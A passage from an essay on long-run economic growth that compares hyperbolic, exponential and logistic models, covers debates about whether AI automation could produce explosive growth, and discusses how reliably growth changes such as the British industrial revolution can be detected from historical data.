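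Growth can continue without this link if population keeps rising for other reasons. In Kremer's general equation, the growth rate of technology is gp/A^(1 − φ). This rate stays constant only if p and A^(1 − φ) grow equally fast. So if population grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ). With n at 1% a year and φ at 0.5, that is 2% a year. On this account, the industrial revolution was part of a feedback runaway that stopped accelerating, although growth continued.

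In a fuller version of Kremer's model, the feedback loop between population and technology doesn't need an outside cause to end. People can only have children so quickly, so as technology improves faster and faster, population eventually falls behind and income per person rises. Once income is high enough, people start to have fewer children, and population growth stops accelerating.

One problem with the 1880 date is that world population growth kept speeding up for about another 80 years, from about 0.8% a year in 1900 to 2% in 1960. If every extra person adds equally to the world's ideas, technology should have kept accelerating too. Davidson's date makes more sense if most new ideas came from richer countries, where birth rates had already fallen. Kremer allows for this in one version of his model, in which people with higher incomes invent more.

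Davidson also considers a rival explanation, that discoveries became much harder to make in the twentieth century. He thinks this is possible but less likely. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the increased difficulty if the population had kept growing with output. In the same models, the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if discoveries had been easier to make.

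According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth explain the acceleration mainly by a change in the structure of the economy around the industrial revolution, which raised growth to a new level, rather than by this kind of loop. If this is right, acceleration ended because the change was complete, not because a loop broke. Davidson thinks both the loop and the structural change mattered.

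Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg summarises, thinks the feedback survived in another form. Parents with fewer children can invest more in each one, and those children may contribute more to technology. He expects progress to keep accelerating. Education has probably helped, but a century of roughly steady growth per person in the United States is hard to reconcile with feedback as strong as Kremer's.

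### Ideas that get harder to find

If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, report an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort has to grow, on average, about three times as fast as technology to keep the rate of progress steady. At that ratio, research effort would have to grow by 6% a year for technology to grow by 2% a year, and it would have to increase eightfold each time technology doubled.

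The number of researchers probably can't keep growing like this forever. Davidson notes that the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, and he thinks income growth will probably slow with it unless AI prevents this. Growth would then resemble the φ = 0.5 column in the table, where it slows without stopping.

People who expect explosive growth reply that machines could do the research. Research effort would then no longer depend on population, because a richer economy could build more machines. But Trammell and Korinek show that automating research alone might not be enough for explosive growth. If people still have to produce everything else, doubling technology roughly doubles output, which pays for about twice as many research machines. On Bloom's estimate, the economy would need eight times as many to keep technology growing at the same rate. Money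 pouring into research would probably cause a burst of rapid progress, but long-run growth would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

Industries vary widely around the average. In semiconductors, research effort grew only about a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. The same feedback would be explosive if automated research needed only chips and chip research hadn't benefited from discoveries in other industries. The estimates for AI are in a later section.

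Automating production makes a bigger difference, because machines can then build more machines and population no longer limits growth. In the simplest case, the economy grows as fast as the machines can copy themselves. If technology also improves the machines, they copy themselves faster each year and growth accelerates.

However, Trammell and Korinek describe forces that could hold growth down even when machines do the research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a thousand times as many researchers might not go much faster than a hundred times as many. Profits could also be a limit, because an inventor makes money only until someone comes up with something better. If better inventions arrived every few weeks, companies would have little reason to pay to develop them.

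### Tasks that only people can do

Explosive growth could also fail because machines can do almost, but not quite, everything. The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated this in spring 2023. They use "explosive" in *The Great Inflection* to mean growth at least ten times as fast as over the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade.

Clancy uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose invention requires a huge number of tasks, and machines take over half of them and finish those almost instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks sit idle, invention goes no faster, because the other half still takes as long as before. If they retrain, each remaining task has twice as many people working on it, so invention takes half the time.

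Now suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks and each task becomes 1% harder. The effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this matches the twentieth century, when people automated a lot of work but US growth didn't accelerate.

In this simple version, people's share of the tasks would have to fall to about a tenth for growth to reach 20%. It would then have to keep falling, because faster progress would presumably make the remaining tasks get harder faster. Davidson makes a similar point about the same economists' model, in which automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. The alternative is to automate every task, so that people are no longer a bottleneck.

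Besiroglu replies that tasks depend on one another less rigidly than this. He thinks AI could raise output 10- to 100-fold even if a quarter of all tasks still needed people. Much of this disagreement depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

The task model in Trammell and Korinek can put numbers on this. Suppose people do everything in an economy, and it then gets unlimited machines for three quarters of the tasks. If one task can't make up for another at all, output can rise at most fourfold. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the limit is 16-fold, and if it is two thirds, the limit is 64-fold. Besiroglu's range is therefore possible, but in each case growth from this source has to end when the economy reaches the limit.

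The growth rate also depends on how long the rise in output takes. A tenfold rise means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but only 8% a year if it takes 30. Even a hundredfold rise over 30 years means growth of just under 17% a year, so partial automation spread over several decades could transform the economy without meeting the definition of explosive growth used in this debate.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than any single obstacle, to prevent explosive growth. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Some knowledge exists only in the heads of people who do the job, so a robot might have to learn it as slowly as an apprentice. New drugs need approval, new buildings need planning permission, and audiences may keep preferring human performers. Where AI faces no obstacles, its products might become so cheap that they make up only a small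 share of the economy.

Besiroglu thinks people would find ways around many of these bottlenecks. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. Investors would have a strong reason to automate the bottlenecks that remained. Clancy answers that this has always been true, yet growth has stayed at about 2%. Besiroglu replies that older machines each automated a small part of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas AI might take over many tasks in one go.

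The twentieth century is good evidence about gradual automation, but it can't settle whether automation by AI would be gradual. In 2023, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy at 10 to 20%, both assuming that AI could do most or all of the work people now do. These figures are judgements rather than outputs of a model.

### Physical ceilings

Growth in the use of matter and energy can't stay exponential for ever. Sandberg notes that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time. After a century, it would be growing by 3% a year, and after a thousand years by 0.3%. Knowledge has more room to grow. Physics also limits how much information an object can hold, but the limit is around 10^43 bits for an object that weighs a kilogram and measures about a metre.

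Trammell and Korinek don't expect natural resources to stop growth soon. Less than 5% of income goes to the owners of natural resources, and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Explosive growth could close that gap quickly. If energy use rose in step with output, it would match the supply from sunlight in about 290 years at 3% growth, but in about 32 years at 30% growth.

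Scarce resources can end acceleration without ending growth. Suppose machines replace workers everywhere, but 5% of income still goes to the owners of land and other things in fixed supply. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, output then grows 20 times as fast as technology, so if technology improves by a steady 1% a year, output grows by a steady 20%. This would meet Nordhaus's threshold for explosive growth, yet growth would have "stalled" in the LessWrong commenter's sense. If nothing could replace the scarce resources, growth would eventually slow.

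### Infinity as a sign of change

An equation that reaches infinity might still be useful before it fails. In the φ = 2 example, knowledge grows by 100% a year in year 49 and by 1,000% a year about five weeks before year 50. Something must stop this acceleration by year 50, but the equation doesn't show what.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, say that singularities don't exist in reality, but that a singularity in a model can signal "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime", as when water boils. The infinite value then means that the present pattern can't last.

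Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera that shows how this might happen by linking population, technology and resources that people can use up. At first, population grows hyperbolically, as in Kremer's simple model. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably falls. If people learn to recycle well enough before that happens, hyperbolic growth lasts longer. If population becomes very large while resources are still plentiful, growth continues to accelerate, but no longer towards infinity at a fixed date. The model can switch from one pattern to another quite suddenly.

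But the date of the singularity is only the latest that growth could stop following the equation, and it is only as reliable as the equation. The change could come much earlier, and it doesn't have to be abrupt or disastrous. In Kremer's account, it happened over decades, as people got richer and chose to have smaller families.

### Runaways that run out of fuel

Engineers call some processes "runaway" even though they eventually end. In thermal runaway, a battery cell gets so hot that the reactions inside it release heat faster than the cell can lose it. The extra heat speeds up the reactions, which release still more heat, until the reacting chemicals run out.

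A runaway diesel engine can burn its own lubricating oil, so switching off the fuel doesn't stop it. It runs until the oil is gone, the engine breaks or somebody blocks the air intake. People have lost their normal means of control, but they may still have another.

An engineer can also recognise thermal runaway while it is happening, by checking whether the cell is producing more heat than it loses. The engineer doesn't need to know how long the chemicals will last. Economists are in a worse position because they have only one world economy to study, whereas engineers learned the signs of runaway by destroying many test cells.

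We could therefore weaken the objector's rule and say that a runaway doesn't stop through its own dynamics within the range considered. Without the phrase "within the range considered", even thermal runaway would fail the test, since the reactions use up the chemicals. Under the weaker rule, the cell is in runaway as long as plenty of those chemicals remain.

"Stop" has to mean a lasting end to acceleration here. If it meant an end to growth, the φ = 0.5 example would count as a runaway even though its growth rate falls from the start. Counting every pause as a stop would mean that a brief slump could disqualify centuries of acceleration.

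On this version, the loop between population and ideas was a runaway while people were poor enough that extra output led to more people. It wasn't a runaway over a range that includes the incomes at which families get smaller, because in Kremer's model the loop itself raised incomes to that level. The two people in the LessWrong thread could both have been right about the industrial revolution if they had different ranges in mind.

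It isn't always obvious what counts as the process's own dynamics, either. Suppose AI puts so many people out of work that voters demand a ban on it. The ban is an outside interruption if the model covers only technology, but a result of the process itself if the model also includes politics.

Whoever applies the test also has to state the range in advance and give a reason for it, because any burst of acceleration passes if the range ends just before the burst does. For a battery, the reason comes from chemistry, but giving one for the economy of 1850 would have required knowing that richer parents were going to want fewer children.

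## What can be inferred from growth curves while growth continues

An observer in 1850 who knew nothing about future family sizes could still have plotted output or population and looked for signs of what would come next. But exponential and logistic paths start out close together, as we saw earlier. How long they remain hard to tell apart depends on the height of the logistic ceiling and the quality of the data.

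### An exponential and a logistic path side by side

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 15 years reaches 2^(t/15) after t years. A logistic path that starts at the same level and almost the same growth rate, but has a ceiling of 100, reaches 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t/15)).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 30 | 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 45 | 8 | 7.5 | 7% |
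| 60 | 16 | 13.9 | 13% |
| 75 | 32 | 24.4 | 24% |
| 90 | 64 | 39.3 | 39% |

Suppose the observer knows the exponential path exactly and takes one measurement to check whether the quantity is still on it. To be reasonably confident, the observer needs a measurement error of at most about half the gap, or 1.5% in year 30 and 6 or 7% in year 60. Few historical figures are that accurate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, quotes margins of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700 and ±75% for the year 1 from a database that climate modellers use.

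Real observers are worse off, because they have to estimate the doubling time from the same figures. An exponential curve fitted to the logistic values for years 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 has a doubling time of 15.8 years and stays within 2.3% of the true values. An error of 2 or 3% could therefore hide the ceiling for 60 years. The forecasts for year 120 would still differ widely, with the fitted curve giving 199 and the logistic path 72.

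A higher ceiling is even harder to detect. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic path reaches 15.8 in year 60, 1.5% below the exponential path.

### Why an exponential curve has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee" where slow growth turns explosive. If a quantity doubles every 15 years, moving 15 years along the curve has the same effect as doubling the numbers on the vertical axis.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 15 years reaches 1,024 after 150 years. On a graph of that period, the line seems to turn upwards around year 105, when it reaches an eighth of its final height. On a graph that covers 300 years, the quantity ends at just over a million, the apparent turn is around year 255, and the first 150 years look flat. Someone's impression of living at the knee of the curve therefore reflects only where their graph ends.

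A logarithmic vertical axis removes the illusion. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, superexponential growth bends upwards and logistic growth bends downwards. But some graphs of long-run growth also put time on a logarithmic scale, counted backwards from a future date, so that hyperbolic growth towards that date becomes a straight line. Hanson counts back from 2050, which he admits is "somewhat arbitrary". He adds a second graph that plots growth rates against levels of output and so doesn't need a date.

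### Predicting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics are a useful comparison because researchers understand the mechanism fairly well and get new figures every day. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to predict when COVID-19 cases would peak in Spain. They took a standard model in which people are susceptible, infected or removed (by recovery or death), and added a group confined at home. People enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another.

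Spain closed schools on 11 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown on 14 March. The model fitted the data up to 29 March well. Castro and colleagues then looked at the range of parameter values that the data allowed. With 26% of these values, the lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak, and with the other 74% it only slowed the spread. The actual peak came around 18 April.

This doesn't quite show that the forecast was wrong, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and the tighter rules may have helped to produce the peak. That makes it hard to check a forecast that assumed nobody would react.

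The number of cases was already falling below its original exponential path, but Castro and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of control. In their model, confinement slows growth even when it is too weak to end the epidemic, in which case growth settles into a second, slower exponential. In their example, which uses middle estimates for Spain, active cases at first double in less than two days. The doubling time then lengthens to about a month and stays there. Someone who had watched it lengthen week after week might easily have expected cases to peak.

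Better data would not remove the uncertainty. When the researchers generated noise-free data from that example and fitted the model to the growing phase, the possible futures still varied widely. The model gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, although they had generated the data from a case in which it wasn't. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even after the real peak, the estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

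The uncertainty was greatest in regions close to the threshold between slowing the epidemic and ending it. In some other regions, the data showed that the first lockdown would almost certainly not be enough. So an observer can sometimes tell early from a curve whether growth will stop, but needs a model to know how near the threshold is. For economic growth, the corresponding threshold is the returns parameter of 1 discussed earlier, and economists have far less data to locate it.

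### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* that gave the world an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population in billions and t is the date in years. The formula's typical error was about 7%. Its growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's later model, so each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the formula gives an infinite population.

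Von Foerster and his two coauthors attributed the growth to cooperation. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition might be more effective. The three therefore didn't expect famine, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, though one with "scholarly equations".

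They put the margin of error on the date at five and a half years. They also claimed that Charlemagne, using the formula and the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure how precisely the population figures fix the date if the formula is right, and don't include the chance that it is wrong.

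The forecast described only what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The authors wanted governments to prevent this by roughly halving the birth rate.

The next table compares the formula with rounded mid-year United Nations estimates. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) | Difference | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
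|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% above | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% above | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.15 | 12% below | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% below | 15.5% | 1% |

The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, yet population stayed above the forecast curve for about three more decades. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In 1994, halfway between the forecast and the date it predicted, Willms still found population ahead in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. By current estimates, population and the curve were about level that year. For October 2026, a few weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives more than a trillion people, compared with an actual population of a little over eight billion.

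Someone comparing only population levels would therefore have thought in 1990 that the formula fit well. In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted, so it rose above the predicted level. Growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but population stayed above the predicted level for another 20 years. Someone comparing growth rates would have seen the break by about 1980, when the formula predicted 2.1% and the actual rate was about 1.8%.

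Growth rates have their own disadvantage because they fluctuate. The world population growth rate dropped sharply around 1960, during the famine in China, and then rose to its highest level ever within a few years. An observer who announced in 1960 that the acceleration had ended would have been a few years early and wrong about the reason. A drop in the rate is convincing only after the rate has stayed low for a while.

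The formula is also easy to adjust after it fails. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, population stopped following the curve around 2000, but a curve with a later date, about 2100, and a slightly different exponent still fits reasonably well. If the predicted date can always be moved after it fails, a good fit to past data is poor evidence for the new date.

Growth in world output might have passed a similar peak. A commenter quoted with *Hyperbolic growth* points out that output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% more recently, even though the economy doubled three times in between. The commenter calls this unprecedented and suggests that the highest growth rates may be behind us. The population case makes this more plausible, but the peak in output growth could also be temporary.

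### Hanson's separate modes

Hanson's exponential modes, mentioned earlier, are an alternative to a smooth hyperbola. In the May 2000 version of his paper, he fitted 54 estimates of world product with a sum of four exponential terms. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|
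| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The comparison favors the exponentials because four terms have eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each), while a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also couldn't say what the third mode was. It seemed to be included mainly because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

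He therefore tried another way to combine an old mode x with a new mode y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, the economy switches suddenly to the larger mode, and if a is close to 0, the change is very slow. With this formula he needed only three modes and got a slightly smaller error. For the change from hunting to farming, a was 2.4, which suggests that farming replaced hunting fairly sharply. For the change from farming to industry, it was 0.094. In this version the industrial mode would not outweigh the old economy until 2020, so the economy's doubling time should have kept falling towards 6.3 years instead of lengthening.

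In Hanson's picture, an observer living through the change might be able to detect a new growth mode early, because it should already be growing at its own fast rate on a small scale long before it affects total output. He suggests the spread of scientific knowledge as a candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. In principle, someone in 1750 could have noticed this difference. But Hanson also says that fast-growing processes almost always slow down when they are limited by the size of the whole economy, and the observer would have had no obvious way to tell which one would be the exception.

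Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming that it will resemble one of the earlier ones. In the four-term model, the industrial era would last until 1963, 2032 or 2066 if output doubled as many times as in one of the three previous modes. In the version he prefers, the dates are 1976 and 1996. Three of these five dates had passed before he finished the paper. The predicted doubling time for the next mode is 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, and by the December version he had changed "weeks" to "days". The range is narrow, but one of the three past changes used to calculate it is the change from growth in animal brains to growth in the human population.

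### Roodman's random path

Roodman returns to smooth acceleration, but adds chance. His model can be written informally as

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world product, s measures how strongly people reinvest it, and δ allows for wear and tear. The important number is B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, it is superexponential. The shocks matter because they accumulate. A plague that delays an invention by a century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly.

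Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, leaving aside wear and tear and luck. His median estimate of the date when output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other versions of his data series give medians from 2041 to 2060. The estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

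That last figure depends on the equation holding, as does von Foerster's margin of five and a half years, so it shouldn't be taken as a probability about the real world. Roodman doesn't take it as one, and says the prediction conflicts with the laws of physics and with recent growth. He thinks that output might still increase enormously, perhaps because of AI, or might collapse, and that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

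Extending the same series from 2000 to 2019 moves Roodman's median date for infinite world output from 2031 to 2047. The predicted date was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. With Brad DeLong's estimates of world output up to 2000, the date is 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman also ran the test that matters most for an observer inside the process. He fitted the model only to the data before each date and calculated how likely the next figure was. The estimates were too unstable to use until about 1500. Output in the first century of the industrial revolution was higher than the model predicted, and output since 1960 has been lower. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reports that the model, fitted to data up to 1700, gives about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820.

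This result suggests that the curve would not have given a clear warning. An economist in 1820 with modern estimates and Roodman's mathematics would have found growth a little surprising, but events with a one-in-ten chance are common. The economist also could not have ruled out that growth had simply been accelerating all along.

The results also depend on which data series is used. Fitted to population alone, the same model predicts a median explosion date of 2175. Fitted to output per person in France, which Roodman uses to represent the most advanced economies, it produces a typical simulated history in which growth explodes before 6600 BC. When he includes estimates back to a million years BC, the model implies a 98% chance that early humans would never have taken off.

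### A long acceleration or a single jump

Ben Garfinkel, in the 2020 post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but doubts that it had been speeding up for thousands of years beforehand. He argues that the ancient data are too poor to support that claim. The increase could have been a single change from one kind of economy to another. If so, the past gives much less reason to expect another increase.

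As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's series has similar weaknesses. He assumes an income of $400 per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills many gaps before 1500 by assuming that incomes rose and fell with population. As a result, incomes in his series fall slightly after the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose.

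Garfinkel also ran a regression on population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, so the data are compatible with steady exponential growth throughout, but it excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman's estimate for population, about half of Kremer's, is at the upper edge. Garfinkel adds that these results are weak evidence if the population figures are unreliable.

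In his reply, Paul Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff appeared earlier, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and he shows why with a calculation. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is not so far from the roughly 40-fold increase in Kremer's figures. An error in one number, the population in the year 0, could remove most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

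Christiano and Garfinkel disagree about what to believe without that evidence. Christiano thinks continuous acceleration is the simpler idea, and that a model with several separate exponentials should fit better just because it has more adjustable numbers. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with a few constant growth rates fits that period badly. Garfinkel answers that farming and industrial economies differed in energy, transport, education and institutions, so they could plausibly have grown in different ways. He also thinks the figures after 1500 are less reliable than they look, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost. Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a jump less likely, unless something caused them all to change together.

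Roodman also objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), when any B above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts, and his own results for the period after 1700 suggest that it does. But he doesn't find this reassuring, because Hanson's growth modes would also lead to infinite output if new ones kept arriving.

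Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. That seems about right for the whole record, but the ambiguity is concentrated before 1500, where it most weakens the case for acceleration. I think Garfinkel has the better argument about the evidence, but that neither side has shown which idea to prefer without it. Christiano draws only a modest practical conclusion from history anyway. His answer to whether growth will soon accelerate again is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a real change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

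### How tests for structural breaks work

Economists call a lasting change in the behaviour of a series a structural break. The simplest test for one, named after Gregory Chow, starts with a suspected date. The economist fits one growth rate to the whole series, then fits separate rates before and after the date, and compares the errors. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the economist checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce.

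If the date is unknown, the economist can repeat the test for every possible date and choose the one that gives the greatest improvement. This requires a stricter standard, because the best of a hundred attempts will often look good by luck. Economists also usually don't test dates near the beginning and end of the series, often the first and last 15%, because too few observations lie on one side to estimate a rate. This kind of test therefore can't find a break in the most recent years.

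A rough calculation shows how long it can take to detect a rise in growth. Suppose average growth has been 1% a year for centuries and then rises to 2%, while growth in individual years typically differs from the average by three percentage points. The average over n years then has a standard error of 3/√n points. If economists already suspect the right date for the rise, they need a difference of about two standard errors, and they have an even chance of seeing one after 36 years. If they have to search for the date, they need about three standard errors, which takes around 80 years, so someone born after the rise could die before the test detects it.

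Larger changes show up much sooner. If growth rises from 1% to 4%, the same calculation shows that detection takes four years if the date of the change is known and nine if it isn't. A rise to 30% would be obvious after the first year, although economists would still have to rule out recovery from a slump. Tests that check each new figure as it arrives avoid the rule about the last 15%, but they still need figures from after the break.

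A positive result can also mislead, because a test that allows only constant growth rates between breaks will find a break even if growth is accelerating smoothly. The date of that break will depend on where the series begins and ends. A test can therefore distinguish Garfinkel's single jump from Roodman's long acceleration only if it also allows for smooth acceleration.

Even with modern data, conclusions depend on which growth models are considered. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In his model, the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He identified those dates in hindsight, and a model with constant percentage growth might date the changes differently.

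*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that the additive model also gives better long-term forecasts, and that professional forecasters' predictions agree with it. Additive and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a short period. If productivity starts at 100, adding 2 each year gives 120 after a decade, and growing by 2% a year gives 122. After 50 years the figures are 200 and 269. Under the additive model, the percentage growth rate falls every year between breaks, so an economist who expected a constant percentage could mistake normal progress for a stall.

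## The industrial revolution as later measured

Nobody in Britain in 1780 could look up how fast the economy was growing. Economic historians estimated its growth in the twentieth century from tax records, farm accounts, parish registers and wage books, and they are still revising those estimates. Most revisions have made the industrial revolution look more gradual.

### Three generations of estimates

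Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the pioneering estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962). According to Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, they had few direct figures for the eighteenth century. They therefore used population as a proxy for most of farming and services, which made up nearly three quarters of their index in 1700. They used excise records for industries that sold at home, and the sum of imports and exports for industries that traded abroad.

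Their index sped up in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s. Harley, who later helped to revise the figures, points out that the first acceleration came from faster population growth and the second from faster growth in foreign trade, so both may only reflect the choice of stand-ins. The index also didn't fit the book's own figures for individual industries. Textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while the index for all manufacturing more than doubled.

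Deane and Cole estimated real output in the nineteenth century by adding up incomes in current money and dividing by a price index. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, says that the price index was unsuitable and made growth look too fast. For example, if money incomes rise by 50% while prices fall by 10%, output has risen by 67%, but using an index that shows prices falling by 20% would give a rise of 88%.

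Nicholas Crafts and Harley replaced these estimates in work that led to a joint paper in 1992. Deane and Cole had assumed that corn consumption per person stayed constant. Crafts instead estimated how much food people would have bought as their incomes and food prices changed. He and Harley also gave the fastest-growing industries less weight, as explained below.

Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, used physical quantities to estimate output for every year. For grain, they multiplied the area sown by the yield per acre, using farm accounts and inventories of dead farmers' goods, then subtracted seed and animal feed. They measured printing by the number of new book titles. They still relied on some assumptions, such as that domestic service grew exactly as fast as population.

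The table gives yearly growth in total output, with the implied doubling time in brackets. The first column comes from Charles Feinstein's 1981 growth accounts, which relied on Deane and Cole.

| Period | Based on Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley | Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | no figure | 0.69% (101 years) | 0.63% (110 years) |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% (63 years) for 1761–1800 | 0.64% (109 years) | 0.81% (86 years) |
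| 1780–1801 | as above | 1.38% (51 years) | 1.54% (45 years) |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7% (26 years) | 1.90% (37 years) | 1.69% (41 years) |
| 1830–1870 | 2.5% (28 years) for 1831–1860 | no figure | 2.40% (29 years) |

In the oldest estimates, the doubling time drops from 63 years to 26 at the turn of the century, while in the newest it takes more than a century to fall from 110 years to 29. Estimates of productivity growth have been revised even more. Crafts reports that the estimate of total factor productivity growth for 1801 to 1830 has fallen from 1.3% a year to about 0.2%.

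Crafts's *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* finds that the mid-eighteenth-century economy was more industrial than the revisers of the 1980s assumed. Output per industrial worker must therefore have grown faster than they thought, though still more slowly than earlier writers claimed.

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) extended the series back to 1270 and found that output per person doubled between then and 1700. An earlier version, *English Economic Growth*, put the average at 0.2% a year, a doubling time of about 350 years. Most of the growth came in two bursts, around the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century. Gregory Clark, who works from wages, rents and profits instead of output, finds incomes no higher during the industrial revolution than 400 years earlier. So economic historians still disagree about whether Britain had been growing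 at all before the industrial revolution.

### How a small sector can distort the total

Cotton and iron were small industries that grew very fast, so estimates of industrial growth depend heavily on how much weight they get. Walther Hoffmann's index of British industry, published in 1955, covered only 56% of industrial output. He scaled up every series in proportion to fill the gap, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. This assumed that the missing industries were growing as fast as the ones he could measure. Crafts and Harley scaled up only the industries other than cotton and iron.

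Suppose that a new industry makes up 2% of an economy and grows by 7% a year, while everything else grows by 0.7%.

| Year | New industry | Everything else | Total | Growth rate of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 98 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 8 | 113 | 120 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 30 | 130 | 159 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 116 | 149 | 265 | 3.5% |

After 20 years the new industry has almost quadrupled, but total output is only about 5% higher than it would have been if the whole economy had grown at 0.7% a year. A factory owner would have seen a dramatic change that a tax collector would hardly have noticed.

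Now suppose a historian gives the new industry a starting weight of 4%, with the industry itself still measured correctly. The estimated growth rate in year 40 rises from 1.9% to 2.7%, and average growth over the 40 years rises from 1.2% to 1.6%.

A lower growth rate also means a richer starting point, because historians know the later years better and work backwards from them. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industry grew about a third more slowly than earlier estimates suggested, so industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as those estimates implied. For example, output that grows by 3% a year for 70 years rises about eightfold, while at 2% it rises fourfold. If both paths end at the same level, the slower one must start twice as high.

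### Productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid output figures before the industrial era and use wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series for such a long period. Their simplest version rests on one equation:

W = (1 − α)A(Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much wages fall when more workers share the same land.

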